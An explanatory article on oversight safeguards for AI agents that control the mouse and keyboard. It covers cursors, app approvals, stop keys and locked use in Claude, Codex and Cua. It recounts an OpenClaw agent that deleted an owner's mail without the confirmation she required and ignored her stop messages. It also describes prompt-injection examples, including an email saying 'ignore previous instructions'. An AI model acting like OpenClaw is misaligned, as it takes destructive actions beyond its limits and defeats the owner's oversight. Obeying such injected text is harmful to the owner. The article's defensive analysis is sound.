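# Safeguards for AI agents that control the mouse and keyboard: visible cursors, confirmations and stop controls

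## How an agent moves the pointer and types

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the interface people use, by reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. Many of these agents run in a virtual machine that holds nothing of value. Others run on a person's own computer, in applications and accounts where that person has already signed in. There, a wrong click can send a message, delete a folder or pay a bill in that person's name. That person, called the owner here, is also responsible for overseeing the agent.

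Safeguards for agents that control the mouse and keyboard include a second cursor that shows where the agent is acting, pauses for the owner to approve an action, and keys that stop the run. All of them depend on what happens between the model's choice of a click and the click itself. They are hard to apply when a single model response contains many actions or a whole program.

### One task through the agent loop

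Take a small job: the owner asks for a picture of a cat, saved to the desktop. The example comes from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models. A model cannot do the job by itself, because it only takes in text and images and returns text. A program around it, the harness, takes the screenshots, carries out the requested actions and applies the rules. The work then runs as follows:

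1. The harness sends the model the owner's request and a list of available actions. Anthropic's current list has 17, from a left click to a pause.
2. The model asks for a screenshot. The harness captures the screen and sends the image.
3. The model replies that it will open the web browser, and requests a left click at the point (512, 742), counted in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot.
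4. The harness translates the request into synthetic input, that is, a click that software produces instead of a physical mouse, and hands it to the operating system.
5. The harness captures a new screenshot and returns it, and the model chooses what to request next.

This repeated cycle is called the agent loop. It ends when the model replies without requesting an action or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's sample code. One response may request several actions, called a batch, which the harness runs in order.

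Step 4 may require the harness to convert the model's coordinates. The harness shrinks screenshots that exceed the model's image limits, so it must scale the coordinates back up by the same factor. On a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, Anthropic's sample formula shrinks the screenshot to about 88% of its width and height, and the requested point (512, 742) becomes roughly (582, 843) on the real screen. Without this conversion, the harness would click about 70 pixels too far left and 100 too high, possibly on a different button.

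The model never touches the mouse. OpenAI's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide for its models, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". In the current version, OpenAI also warns developers that a request can arrive with the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing the request, and nothing has happened on the screen yet. Supervision can take place between request and execution, when the harness can test a rule, ask the owner or obey a stop request before the next action runs.

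The loop also leaves the agent blind for part of the time. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put it in the notation of agent theory. At step *t* the computer is in some state, of which the agent receives only a partial view, the observation *o*ₜ. It then draws an action from a probability distribution:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i* )

Here *i* is the owner's instruction and π is the policy, the agent's learned tendency to choose one action over another. The 87 agents reviewed usually took screenshots only after actions. If a new email then shifts the list by one row, or the owner drags a window aside, the agent aims its next click using an outdated screenshot. The agent also draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same screen and instruction can produce different clicks.

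### Three routes for one click

The harness can deliver the requested click in several ways, and they look very different to someone at the screen.

The simplest way for an agent to use the pointer is to click at screen coordinates. Cua, a company that builds tools for computer-use agents, explains in *Drive any macOS app in the background without stealing the cursor* that the usual macOS function for this feeds the click into the same event stream as the physical mouse. The owner sees the pointer jump to the target, the target window come forward, and the click take effect. Typed text goes wherever the keyboard focus is.

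A program can instead send input to one application, by posting the event to a single process on macOS or sending a message to a single window on Windows. The owner's pointer doesn't move. If the window is in view, the owner sees text appear in a field or a page scroll; if another window covers it, the owner sees nothing. However, applications may ignore such input. Chromium, the browser engine beneath Chrome and many desktop applications, silently drops clicks sent through macOS's ordinary per-process function. The 3D program Blender and many games accept only input that looks like it comes from a real pointer, so Cua's driver briefly activates their window and clicks with the real pointer. Cua concedes that the cursor then visibly jumps, although focus returns to the owner's application within a frame or two.

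The last route needs no pointer, real or simulated. Operating systems keep an accessibility tree for screen readers and similar aids, which lists each window's buttons, fields and menus with their roles and labels. A program can find the "Save" button in this tree and trigger it directly. The owner sees only the result, such as a dialog closing by itself. Cua's driver tries this route first. Cua reports that on Windows, even when the model supplies a pixel position, the driver looks up the control under that pixel and triggers it by name if it can. The route fails when the tree describes an application's controls badly. Sager and colleagues found that the Windows tree is often incomplete because of the variety of toolkits and old programs. Drawing surfaces may have no entries.

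None of this lets the harness confirm that a click worked. Cua distinguishes between delivering an event and changing the application, and its driver marks a result as confirmed only when it can read the change back through the accessibility interface. An owner reading a log of delivered clicks can therefore see only what the agent tried to do.

### Foreground and background control

Foreground control uses the owner's real pointer and keyboard focus. Cua's *What is computer use* says this works in every application but requires the owner and agent to take turns, because the task can fail if either clicks while the other is busy. Under background control, the harness sends input to one application and leaves the owner's pointer and focus alone, so the owner can write a letter in one window while the agent answers mail in another.

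When an agent works in the foreground, the owner can't use the machine, but can hardly miss that something is happening and can usually see where. Background control lets the owner keep using the machine but removes that signal. Nous Research, whose Hermes Agent runs on Cua's driver, describes a mail search in which the email application never comes to the front and the owner's cursor never moves. This is convenient, but the owner can't tell from the screen whether the agent is reading the wrong mailbox or doing nothing.

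Drawing a cursor for the agent can restore some of the signal. Nous Research's *Computer Use* describes this overlay as "cosmetic" because clicks and typing work without it. Hermes turns it off by default on macOS, where it uses processor time even when idle, and on Linux desktops with the older X11 display system, where it can get stuck over the whole screen and block input. On a Mac with default settings, the agent therefore acts in the background without a cursor to show where. Hermes does treat background and foreground actions as separate approvals, and permission for background clicks never extends to foreground clicks.

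### Visibility, consent and interruption

Safeguards for these agents have three separate aims. Visibility means the owner can tell that the agent is acting, and where. Consent means certain actions wait until the owner approves them. Interruption means a stop request takes effect before the action the owner wanted to prevent.

A visible cursor, a confirmation prompt and a stop control can each work and still fail to prevent a mistake if the other two are missing. For example, an agent may be about to email an invoice to the wrong client. With only a visible cursor, the owner may see it move to the Send button and click, but has no chance to approve the action and no time to react. With only a confirmation prompt, the harness asks before sending, but the owner approves too quickly, and the agent carries on behind other windows without reading stop requests until the task is over. With only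 a stop key, the owner could halt the agent before its next action, but this is of little use because the agent works unseen and asks for nothing, so the owner has no reason to press the key.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, set OpenClaw, an agent that takes orders through chat messages, to work on her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces her post and a screenshot of the chat. The agent reported its commands as it ran them, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. It did not ask for approval, and it ignored the stop messages she sent from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she ended the run by going to the computer and killing the processes. She could follow the deletion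 almost line by line but could not prevent it. A cursor on the screen would have added nothing, because the agent worked through typed commands. The evidence is one person's account with screenshots, which the press retold.

### Model, harness and operating system

A developer can try to keep these promises in three places. Training and written instructions can give the model habits, such as asking before it deletes something. The harness can check each request in code. The operating system, which sits below both, controls which programs may read the screen or inject input, and some systems also mark injected events as such.

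Hermes uses all three. Its instructions forbid the model to click on permission dialogs or type passwords. Its code blocks certain key combinations, including those that empty the trash or log the owner out. Windows prevents an agent with ordinary rights from clicking in a window that runs with administrator rights. Nous Research notes that such a click is reported as successful but does nothing, while some keystrokes still get through.

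Of the three, the trained habit is the weakest. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that models are probabilistic, so training and prompts shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it is able to do. The company's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, says that written instructions likewise influence what Claude attempts but not what the program around it allows. An instruction can also get lost. Yue had tried her agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. She believes that the volume of the real one triggered compaction, a step that condenses a long conversation to make room, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. If she is right, her instruction to "confirm before acting" was part of the text that the software could shorten. A confirmation in the harness's code would have survived,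 because the code runs the same test however long the conversation gets.

Code can test only the information it receives. The harness can identify the action from a request to press the button labelled "Send", but not from a request to click at (512, 742). One of OpenAI's sample programs handles this by locating the one permitted control on the page and refusing any click outside its edges. It repeats the test just before the click, in case the page has moved since the approval. A rule also covers only the cases written into it. Hermes blocks the keyboard shortcut for emptying the trash, but the agent can still click the same command in a menu if that click receives the separate approval required for clicks.

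Attackers use prompt injection, which is text in a page, document or image that an agent wrongly obeys as if it were the owner's instruction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an email in the owner's inbox that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An agent that works from screenshots is exposed to anything that can appear on the screen, and OpenAI also warns of interface elements that imitate messages from the user or the system. Developers train models to resist these attacks. Anthropic also runs classifiers on the screenshots, and when they find a suspicious instruction, they prompt the model to check whether it came from the user.

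This helps a good deal, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark for such attacks, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt over a hundred attempts. Because attacks can still succeed, OpenAI tells developers to put controls in the application and its environment as well as in the model's instructions, and never to treat on-screen text as permission. An injected email can change what the model requests but not the harness's rules, so if forwarding mail needs approval, the harness holds the ten messages until the owner approves them. The owner still has to notice that the recipient is a stranger.

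## Claude on a shared desktop: app approvals, a notice and the Esc key

Anthropic offers subscribers a version of Claude that works on their own Mac or Windows PC, in accounts they are already signed in to. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced it for the Claude desktop app on 23 March. Screen control came to the terminal version of Claude Code a week later, according to Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026). The desktop app also contains Cowork, which handles office work such as research, documents and spreadsheets. Screen control is off until the owner turns it on.

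Claude uses the mouse only when no other tool fits the task. If it has a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, it uses that. Otherwise it tries a typed command or a browser tool first. A mail search through the Gmail connector therefore doesn't move the pointer or need approval for a mail program. The safeguards described here cover the remaining work, mostly in desktop programs that Claude can't operate any other way.

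### From the first request to an approved app

Suppose a Mac owner asks Claude, in the terminal, to find last month's invoices in her mail program and save them to a folder. According to Anthropic's guide to the terminal version, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, macOS requires two permissions on first use: Accessibility, which lets Claude click and type, and Screen Recording, which lets it see the screen. The owner grants both to the program that runs Claude. Neither is limited to the mail program, so Anthropic's harness has to restrict Claude to particular apps. Windows has no equivalent step, and the switch in the desktop app's settings takes effect at once.

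The harness then shows a prompt in the terminal asking the owner to approve access to the mail program. The prompt lists the apps Claude is asking to control, any extra permissions, such as clipboard access, and the number of other apps the harness will hide. The owner chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny". Claude can request several apps in one prompt, so one answer may cover both the mail program and Finder.

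For some apps the prompt carries an extra warning. The harness also limits what Claude can do in an approved app, according to the app's category. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the reference for the desktop version, describes three levels, which the owner cannot change. On a Mac, the warnings and levels combine as follows:

| App | Warning before approval | What Claude can do after approval |
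| :- | :- | :- |
| Terminals and code editors | Equivalent to shell access | See, click and scroll, but not type |
| Finder | Can read or write any file | Full control |
| System Settings | Can change system settings | Full control |
| Browsers | None listed | See only |
| Trading platforms | None listed | See only |
| Mail programs and all other apps | None listed | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts |

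The limit on terminals stops Claude from typing commands there. It is weaker in a code editor, where clicking a "Run" button may start a program. Finder and System Settings have no such limit, so the main protection is the warning, which works only if the owner reads it. Claude can see a browser but not click in it, so web tasks are directed to Anthropic's browser tools, which have their own approvals.

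Anthropic's reference for the desktop app describes trading platforms as view-only, but its *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default. The difference matters because view-only access still puts account balances into screenshots. In the desktop app, an owner can block a trading app by adding it to a list of denied apps, and the harness then rejects any request for it without asking. The terminal version does not have this list yet.

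When Claude takes its first action on the screen, its session also takes a lock. A second Claude session that tries to use the computer gets an error naming the session that holds the lock, so the two can't control the pointer at the same time. Anthropic describes the lock only as applying between Claude sessions, so it may not block another company's agent or the owner's own clicks.

The harness then hides the other visible apps, so that Claude works only with those the owner approved and unrelated windows stay out of the screenshots. It leaves the terminal window visible to the owner but excludes it from the images sent to the model.

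Anthropic gives two reasons for this. The owner can follow the session in the terminal, and the terminal's text cannot return to the model through a screenshot. That text includes Claude's own commentary, approval prompts and perhaps passages Claude has quoted from an email. If the model saw it in the next screenshot, it could mistake its own words, or an attacker's words it had just repeated, for something new on the screen. Leaving the terminal out of screenshots prevents this confusion, but it does not protect against a malicious email in the mail program, which Claude has to read to do its job.

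### What the owner sees midway

The terminal version shows a macOS notification with the text "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop" the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. A turn is everything Claude does between one message from the owner and its final reply. A second notification appears when Claude is done.

One turn can contain a single click or half an hour of clicking. If the first notice appears at 10:00 and Claude works until 10:30, an owner who returns at 10:10 has missed it, because macOS banners normally disappear after a few seconds. She can find the notice in her past notifications, but it doesn't show whether Claude is still working, so she has to infer that from the absence of the second notice.

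She has other clues. Most of her windows have disappeared, the pointer may be moving in the mail program, and the terminal shows the session's progress. Together these are hard to miss, but she can see what Claude is trying to do only in the terminal. Someone else walking past may see only a mail program in use.

In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the notice appeared when the session acquired the lock. By October, sessions kept the lock until they exited, even after finishing a task, so a notice tied to the lock would have appeared only once in a long session. With the notice tied to each turn instead, the owner gets a new one whenever she gives Claude another task that needs the screen.

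In September, Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported that Claude's desktop app could now work in the background on a Mac. It does so by default on macOS 15 and later. Claude generally waits if the owner is typing. It asks permission to take over the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. Owners can return to the older arrangement by choosing "Full control" in the settings.

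When Claude works in the background, no moving pointer shows her that it is acting. Anthropic also describes no border, icon or second cursor in the desktop app that stays on the screen while Claude is acting. That leaves the conversation in the Claude window, if she has it in view.

In the Code tab, the programming part of the app, the owner can choose how much the conversation shows. The normal view collapses Claude's actions into summaries. "Verbose" shows every tool call and intermediate step, while "Summary" shows only Claude's final responses and the changes it made. Anthropic recommends the summary view for scanning several sessions quickly, but it gives the owner the least information about each session while it is running.

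### The Esc key

In the terminal version, the owner can stop Claude by pressing Esc, whichever app is in front. Ctrl+C also works, but only in the terminal. The hidden apps then return and the owner has control again.

A stop key that works everywhere has to reach the harness before it reaches the app in front. The harness also consumes the key press, so the app never receives it. Anthropic explains that this prevents prompt injection from using Esc to close dialogs. For example, an email might tell Claude to press Esc as soon as a security warning appears, which could close the warning before the owner has read it if the harness let the key press through.

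That protection requires the harness to catch the Esc presses that Claude generates as well as the owner's. Anthropic does not explain whether or how the harness tells them apart. If it treats them alike, the malicious email can only stop the run, which is harmless, but Claude also cannot use Esc to close an ordinary menu. If Claude's presses reach the app, catching the owner's would not protect the dialog. Operating systems can mark some key presses as software-generated, so a harness could in principle distinguish Claude's from the owner's.

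Background control makes it less clear what Esc does. An owner who is writing in one window while Claude works in another may press Esc to close a search box. If the key is still a global stop, she halts Claude by accident and the search box stays open, but if it isn't, she needs another way to stop Claude. For Cowork, Anthropic promises that the owner can stop Claude "at any point" but does not name the control. The Code tab has a stop button, and Esc is listed there as a shortcut that applies within the tab.

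Anthropic says that Esc aborts the current action immediately. If Claude is typing an email, the owner might be left with half a sentence. A click is harder to interrupt because it takes almost no time. Once the mail program has received a click on "Send", stopping Claude doesn't recall the message, and Anthropic describes no step where the harness undoes completed actions. The guide to the terminal version doesn't specify what happens to the remaining actions if Esc interrupts a batch.

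In the Code tab, the owner can also type a correction while Claude is working. Unlike the stop button, this does not interrupt the running action, and Claude reads the correction only when that action is complete. If Claude is already moving to the Send button, it may read "Don't send it yet" too late.

Pressing Esc stops Claude but does not withdraw its app approvals, which last for the session. In June, Esc also released the lock, but Anthropic now says that the session keeps the lock until it exits. An owner who presses Esc because Claude has opened the wrong message can correct Claude and continue without approving the mail program again. If she presses it because she no longer trusts the session, she should exit, since the session would otherwise still have its approvals when she gives her next instruction.

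### Approving a mail program

Once the owner chooses "Allow for this session", Claude has full control of the mail program. It can search for invoices, as the owner wanted, but it can also reply to a client, forward a contract or delete a folder, because all of these require the same clicks and keystrokes. The approval is for the program rather than a particular task, and Anthropic doesn't describe any further prompt asking the owner to approve each of these steps.

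Anthropic asks for narrower approvals elsewhere in the same desktop app. In the Code tab's Manual mode, Claude shows the owner each proposed file edit and asks before making it. In the built-in browser, the owner must approve each new site and can limit the approval to a single action. Classifiers review Claude's clicks and typing on external sites and trigger a permission prompt if they flag something, even in modes that otherwise skip prompts. Anthropic says Claude won't buy anything or create an account on an approved site without the owner's input.

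Native programs are harder to cover this way because the harness may have only coordinates to go by. Even so, it is odd that the owner may have to approve a one-line change to a text file but get no prompt before Claude sends a message in her name.

App approvals also have gaps. If Claude clicks a link in the mail program, the link may open in Chrome even though the owner never approved Chrome. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. Merely opening a link can sometimes have an effect, such as confirming a subscription. Likewise, Claude cannot interact directly with an app on the denied list, but may affect it through an app the owner has allowed.

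After approving an app, the owner relies on Claude's training and Anthropic's automatic checks to guard against harmful clicks. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, modifying or deleting files, and handling sensitive data. It also scans the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the model as it processes text and images, for signs of prompt injection. These checks can catch hidden instructions in an email, but they are less suited to catching Claude's own mistakes, such as replying to the wrong one of two clients with the same surname, because no attacker is involved and sending mail is part of the job.

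Anthropic acknowledges that nothing isolates Claude from the owner's applications when it uses the screen. By contrast, VentureBeat reported at the launch that Cowork normally handles files and commands inside a virtual machine. Anthropic warns that Claude may occasionally act outside the boundaries it was trained to observe, and tells owners to block sensitive apps rather than rely on those boundaries. It advises against giving Claude access to banking, healthcare and government apps, and strongly advises against using screen control in apps that contain other people's personal information.

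That last warning covers almost every mail program. Taken literally, it rules out the invoice task and much of the other office work people might want such an agent to do. An overly broad approval poses little risk to owners who follow the warning, but those who don't are relying on safeguards that Anthropic does not consider sufficient for this use.

### Tasks sent from a phone

The notice and the Esc key both rely on somebody being at the computer. Dispatch, a feature of Cowork, lets the owner send a task from a phone for Claude to carry out on the desktop. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* now describes it as a limited beta open only to existing users. The computer must be awake with the Claude app open. Claude can use screen control for these tasks if it is turned on.

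Suppose the owner sends the invoice request from a train. Dispatch may divide it into several child tasks, each with its own session. She can't see notifications on the computer or use its keyboard. Her phone receives a message when the task is finished or Claude needs approval, but between those messages, as Anthropic's *Run tasks in the background with Dispatch* says, "you don't watch each step". She can check whether a task is running, waiting for her or finished, and open its transcript in the desktop app's sidebar to see the steps Claude took.

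Some of the rules do allow for her absence. In Code sessions that Dispatch starts, an app approval expires after 30 minutes instead of lasting for the whole session. If a task needs permission, for example to run a command, Claude forwards the request to her. Anthropic says that a request is automatically denied if she doesn't answer within ten minutes.

Refusing by default is sensible, since an owner who hasn't answered hasn't agreed to anything. However, the task then continues without the refused action, which can cause problems if a later step depends on it. Suppose the owner asked Claude to save the invoices in her emails to an archive folder and then delete the emails. Claude needs her permission to save to that folder, and she doesn't answer. If Claude then deletes the emails, which it can do because it already has control of the mail program, the invoices are lost. A careful agent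 would notice the problem and stop, but the ten-minute rule doesn't require it to.

The 30-minute limit also helps, but only partly. It keeps an approval given at breakfast from lasting all day, but within the half hour Claude can still send or delete many messages while the owner sees nothing on her phone.

A task started through Dispatch can also ignore restrictions that the owner wrote. Claude Code lets her store settings in a project folder, including permission rules and hooks, which are small programs that run at set points and can check what Claude does. If Cowork can also reach that folder, a Code task started by Dispatch ignores those settings because, Anthropic explains, a Cowork task could have changed them. This stops one agent from loosening the rules for another, but it also drops any stricter rules the owner added. The settings still apply when she opens the same folder from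 the Code tab.

Anthropic tells owners to know how to "quickly disconnect or revoke access" before they turn Dispatch on. Its Dispatch guides describe no equivalent of the Esc key on the phone. The owner can send another message, but that may achieve little once the agent is busy, as Summer Yue found when she messaged OpenClaw while it was deleting mail. She was close enough to run to her computer, but a Dispatch owner may not be.

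John Voorhees of the Apple-focused site MacStories tested Dispatch on the day screen control launched. Of the requests that VentureBeat lists from his review, six worked and six failed. Claude found a screenshot and summarised an email, but could not open the Shortcuts app or send the screenshot through iMessage. Voorhees judged Dispatch not good enough to rely on away from the desk. This was one reviewer's experience in March, before background control and several newer models were released. The failures he met were unfinished tasks, which an owner can see in the result. A message sent to the wrong client would be harder to spot, because Dispatch reports the outcome and the owner has to open the transcript to see how Claude reached it.

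## Agents with their own cursor: Cua Driver and Codex

Cua Driver and OpenAI's Codex each draw their own cursor when they work in the background, unlike Claude's desktop app. Cua Driver is the open-source program that Hermes uses, and developers can also connect it to other agents, including Claude Code. Codex began as a coding agent and has been able to operate ordinary Mac apps since April 2026. With either one, the owner can watch a second cursor move to a button while her own pointer stays where she left it.

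One part of the software draws the agent's cursor and another does the clicking, so the drawn cursor can be missing or wrong even when the clicks go through.

### The cursor in Cua Driver

Suppose the owner asks an agent to find a client's invoice in her mail program and forward it to her accountant while she writes a report in another window. According to Cua's *Personalize the agent cursor*, the driver meanwhile draws a coloured pointer with a white outline and a glow. The pointer floats gently even when the agent is idle. It has separate animations for clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing, and another for observing, when the agent only reads the window.

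A badge under the pointer carries the session's name, such as "research". While an action is under way, the badge also shows two labels:

- "Background" or "foreground" is the way the driver delivers the input.
- "Ax", "pixel", "browser" or "desktop" is the kind of target: a control in the accessibility tree, a point in one window, a web page, or a point on the whole screen.

Cua's driver can confirm only actions that go through the accessibility tree, so after a click labelled "pixel", the agent has to look at the window again to see whether anything changed.

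Developers can replace the pointer's design, but Cua draws the labels itself, so a custom theme can't change what "background" means. The session name is less reliable because whoever starts the session chooses it, so an agent that is deleting mail could have a cursor named "research". Cua only strips control characters from the name and shortens it if it's long.

### Clicks without a cursor

Cua calls the cursor a visual aid and warns that it is "not a security indicator, consent prompt, or proof that an action succeeded" because of how the cursor is built. *Inside Windows computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) explains that on Windows the driver draws the cursor in a transparent window covering all the monitors, but sends clicks separately, without needing this window. The owner can't use the window to interact with the agent either, because if she clicks on the agent's cursor, her click passes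 through to whatever is underneath.

The cursor can be absent for ordinary reasons. One command turns it off. On a Mac, the driver draws it only while running as a continuous service, and according to Cua's *FAQ*, one-shot commands typed at the command line don't display it. An agent using these commands could press any button in the mail program without a cursor appearing.

An agent might hide its own cursor, because the command to do so has the same form as the commands for clicking and typing. Cua's list of what the default permission mode allows and denies doesn't include this command. A developer can prevent this by writing a policy file that lists the tools the agent may call and leaving the command out.

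The cursor can also play its click animation when the application ignores the click. The driver reports to the agent when it could not confirm an effect or suspects there was none. The cursor doesn't show this to the owner, because none of its twelve animations represents a failed or doubtful action. As a similar check on the agent's answers, Cua's *Quickstart* has new users ask it to calculate 6 × 7 in the calculator app and read the result off the display, because a model can answer 42 without opening the app.

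Background clicks work without Codex's floating cursor, so Bridge's *macOS can support two cursors at the same time*, by the developer of a competing agent, calls it "really just visual theater". But when the owner is busy in another window, the cursor may be the only visible sign that an agent is working, if she notices it. It's worth having as long as nobody takes its absence to mean that the agent has stopped.

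Cua ends an unnamed session after five idle minutes, which removes the agent's cursor, and starts a new session when the agent next acts. If the agent is waiting for the client to reply, the owner may see the cursor vanish and conclude that the job is over.

### Asking and stopping in Cua

Cua's *Set permissions* explains that in the default mode the driver clicks and types without prompting, so a cursor over the Send button doesn't mean that the owner has agreed to the email. The driver needs a separate grant for some things, such as attaching to a browser profile where the owner is signed in, but it never opens a confirmation window of its own. Any confirmation prompt, such as one before the agent forwards an invoice, has to come from the harness.

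Cua offers a stricter mode for agents that run unattended. The developer sets an expiry time and lists the permitted tools and apps, and the driver refuses everything else. Anything on the list runs without a confirmation prompt. Like Claude's app approvals, the list doesn't restrict recipients, so the agent could still send the invoice to a stranger.

The owner stops an agent by entering a command in a terminal, either to end one session or to suspend the whole driver until she restarts it. Typing a command is slower than pressing a key such as Esc, especially for someone who doesn't have a terminal open. But the driver checks permission before every call, so a suspension should take effect before the next click, even if the harness has several more waiting from the same model response.

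### Two agents and a misplaced cursor

Since June 2026, several agents have been able to use the driver in parallel, each with its own cursor on Windows and macOS, according to Cua's *Changelog* (2026). They still share one screen and one keyboard, so the driver delivers their native input one action at a time.

On the Mac, this arrangement caused a problem that Cua (2026) described in its public issue tracker on 1 June. The driver drew all the cursors in a single overlay window, which could occupy only one place in the stack of windows on the screen. The driver put this overlay just above the window that an agent had used last.

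Suppose the owner has her mail program in front and a browser behind it, with an agent in each. When the mail agent clicks, the overlay moves above the mail program. The overlay also contains the browser agent's cursor, so that cursor now appears on top of the mail program, though it is pointing at a button in the browser. If that button is directly behind the mail program's Send button, the browser agent appears to be about to send an email.

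When the browser agent acts next, the overlay should drop to just above the browser. The mail agent's cursor would then disappear behind the mail program, even though the owner can see that window in full. In both cases the input reaches the right application and only the cursor display is wrong, but the owner may stop the wrong agent as a result.

Cua's proposed fix gives each agent's cursor its own overlay, directly above the window the agent is using. Any window that covers the mail program would then also cover the mail agent's cursor. Each cursor would be drawn at the correct depth, but a user whose report fills the screen would not see any agent's cursor.

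Cua has a separate tool for hidden windows. Cua's *PiP Preview (Experimental)* describes a small window for the Mac, off by default, that stays on top of the owner's other apps. After each action, it shows a screenshot of the agent's target and a short line such as "click element_index=2". The owner can follow the mail program this way without uncovering it. However, she sees the email only after the agent has sent it, and the line gives the button's number rather than its name. Disabling the cursor overlay when starting the driver also disables the preview, because both depend on the same part of the driver.

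### Codex on a Mac

OpenAI put more work into the look of its cursor. MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, a review from the day after the April launch, describes a pointer that moves along playful paths, wiggles while the model is thinking and takes its colour from the desktop wallpaper. The wiggle helps users tell a thinking agent from a stalled one. The review doesn't mention a session name or delivery label like Cua's.

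Codex reads an app mainly through its accessibility tree and falls back on screenshots and coordinates. It can work in several apps at once. The reviewer asked for a summary of news from Slack, a social media app and a feed reader, and Codex scrolled and clicked through all three with parallel cursors while he did his email. Another task, testing automations in Apple's Shortcuts app, had been running for six hours when he wrote the review, which is too long for anyone to watch even a well-drawn cursor.

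OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* warns that Codex has trouble keeping track of the window when two tasks run in the same app. It also advises owners to give Codex a different browser from the one they are using, because Codex takes control of the app it operates, even though the owner's pointer may be free.

Before Codex uses the mail program for the first time, it asks the owner for permission. If she chooses "Always allow", Codex will use that app in future tasks without asking again. OpenAI's Codex documentation recommends this only for apps she trusts Codex to use automatically. This approval lasts until she removes the app from a list in the settings, whereas Claude's app approvals end with the session at the latest.

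The prompt also shows the owner which app Codex is about to use. Once she has chosen "Always allow" for her mail program, Codex can open it next month without asking again, and only the cursor will show her that it has. OpenAI says that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions, so she can't rely on it to ask before sending an email. Computer use has since come to the ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells owners to review their always-allowed apps and remove access they no longer need.

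OpenAI also blocks Codex from operating terminal apps or its own window, because either could let it get around its security rules. If it could click in its own window, it could answer its own permission requests. It also can't enter an administrator's credentials or approve macOS security and privacy prompts, so it can't give another program access to the screen. Anthropic is slightly less strict about terminals and lets Claude click in them but not type.

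Codex can still operate ordinary apps, including some sensitive ones. jxnl.co's *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026), a developer's account of daily use, lists finance apps and System Settings. The developer had Codex wait for an Amazon representative and ask for a refund for a stolen package, and the refund was done by the time the developer had finished taking a shower.

The same developer stays present for payments, credentials and account changes, and keeps a written instruction for Codex to ask before sending, publishing or purchasing. A refund is similar to these actions but may not count as one of them. Like any written instruction, this one also can't block a click. The owner may have little to inspect afterwards. Codex has a pane for reviewing changed files, but OpenAI warns that changes made through desktop apps may not appear there until the app saves them to disk and the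 project tracks them. A sent email might never appear in the pane.

### Codex on Windows

Codex gained computer use on Windows on 29 May 2026, and it works differently there. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* repeats OpenAI's statement that Codex runs on the active desktop, cannot work in the background of the same Windows session, and moves the pointer itself. OpenAI's newer guide for the ChatGPT desktop app mentions no change to this.

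Because Codex uses the real pointer, the owner can't write her report while it forwards the invoice, but she can see the mail program and the pointer moving in it. She may not be able to tell who is moving the pointer if a colleague has remote access or her own hand is on the mouse. In *Isolated agent browser + computer-control indicator + multi-language UI (Spanish)*, Alvaro_Avaca asked the makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, for a permanent banner during desktop control, because without one "it's hard to know who is moving the cursor". This is one user's request about another product, but any agent that uses the real pointer can cause the same confusion.

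An owner who is away from her Windows PC can start and steer Codex tasks from her phone, but the Japanese news site PC Watch notes that the PC must stay unlocked and online for the work to continue. Anyone who walks past can read her mail or use her accounts. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) confirms that Windows had no counterpart to the Mac's locked-use feature at that time. Codex also can't answer Windows administrator prompts, so a task that runs into one has to wait for the owner.

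### Locked use, step by step

Mac owners originally faced a similar choice, because Codex stopped working in apps when the Mac locked. In May 2026 OpenAI added locked use, an optional feature that lets it continue. For the invoice, the process runs as follows:

1. The owner turns the feature on in advance. Codex installs an authorization plug-in, a type of component that Apple allows to take part in unlocking a Mac.
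2. She locks the Mac, leaves the house and sends the task from her phone.
3. When the task needs the mail program, Codex checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted computer-use turn. If it doesn't, Codex refuses and she has to unlock the Mac by hand.
4. The Mac unlocks temporarily. Codex covers every display and blocks local use, so that nobody in the room can read the screen or work on the machine.
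5. Codex finds the invoice and forwards it behind the cover.
6. If somebody touches the keyboard, trackpad or mouse in the meantime, Codex locks the Mac again. It can't unlock it automatically until the owner has unlocked it herself.

MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes a picture OpenAI published of the cover, which displays "Codex is Using Your Mac" and an instruction to press any key or click to unlock. Doing so presumably brings up the normal lock screen, since OpenAI says local input relocks the Mac.

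This is a good physical stop because a colleague can use it without a password, without finding a particular key and without knowing what Codex is. An accidental key press interrupts the task but doesn't give access to the user's mail.

However, OpenAI promises only that the Mac relocks, not that the task ends. Codex can also edit files and run commands, which may not need an unlocked screen. When the owner enters her password to see what went wrong, she also lifts the pause on automatic unlocking. If she interrupted Codex because it had picked the wrong invoice, she should cancel the task too.

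With locked use on, locking the Mac also no longer stops Codex from acting in apps. Before this feature, an owner worried about a running task could lock the screen and know that Codex would stop clicking.

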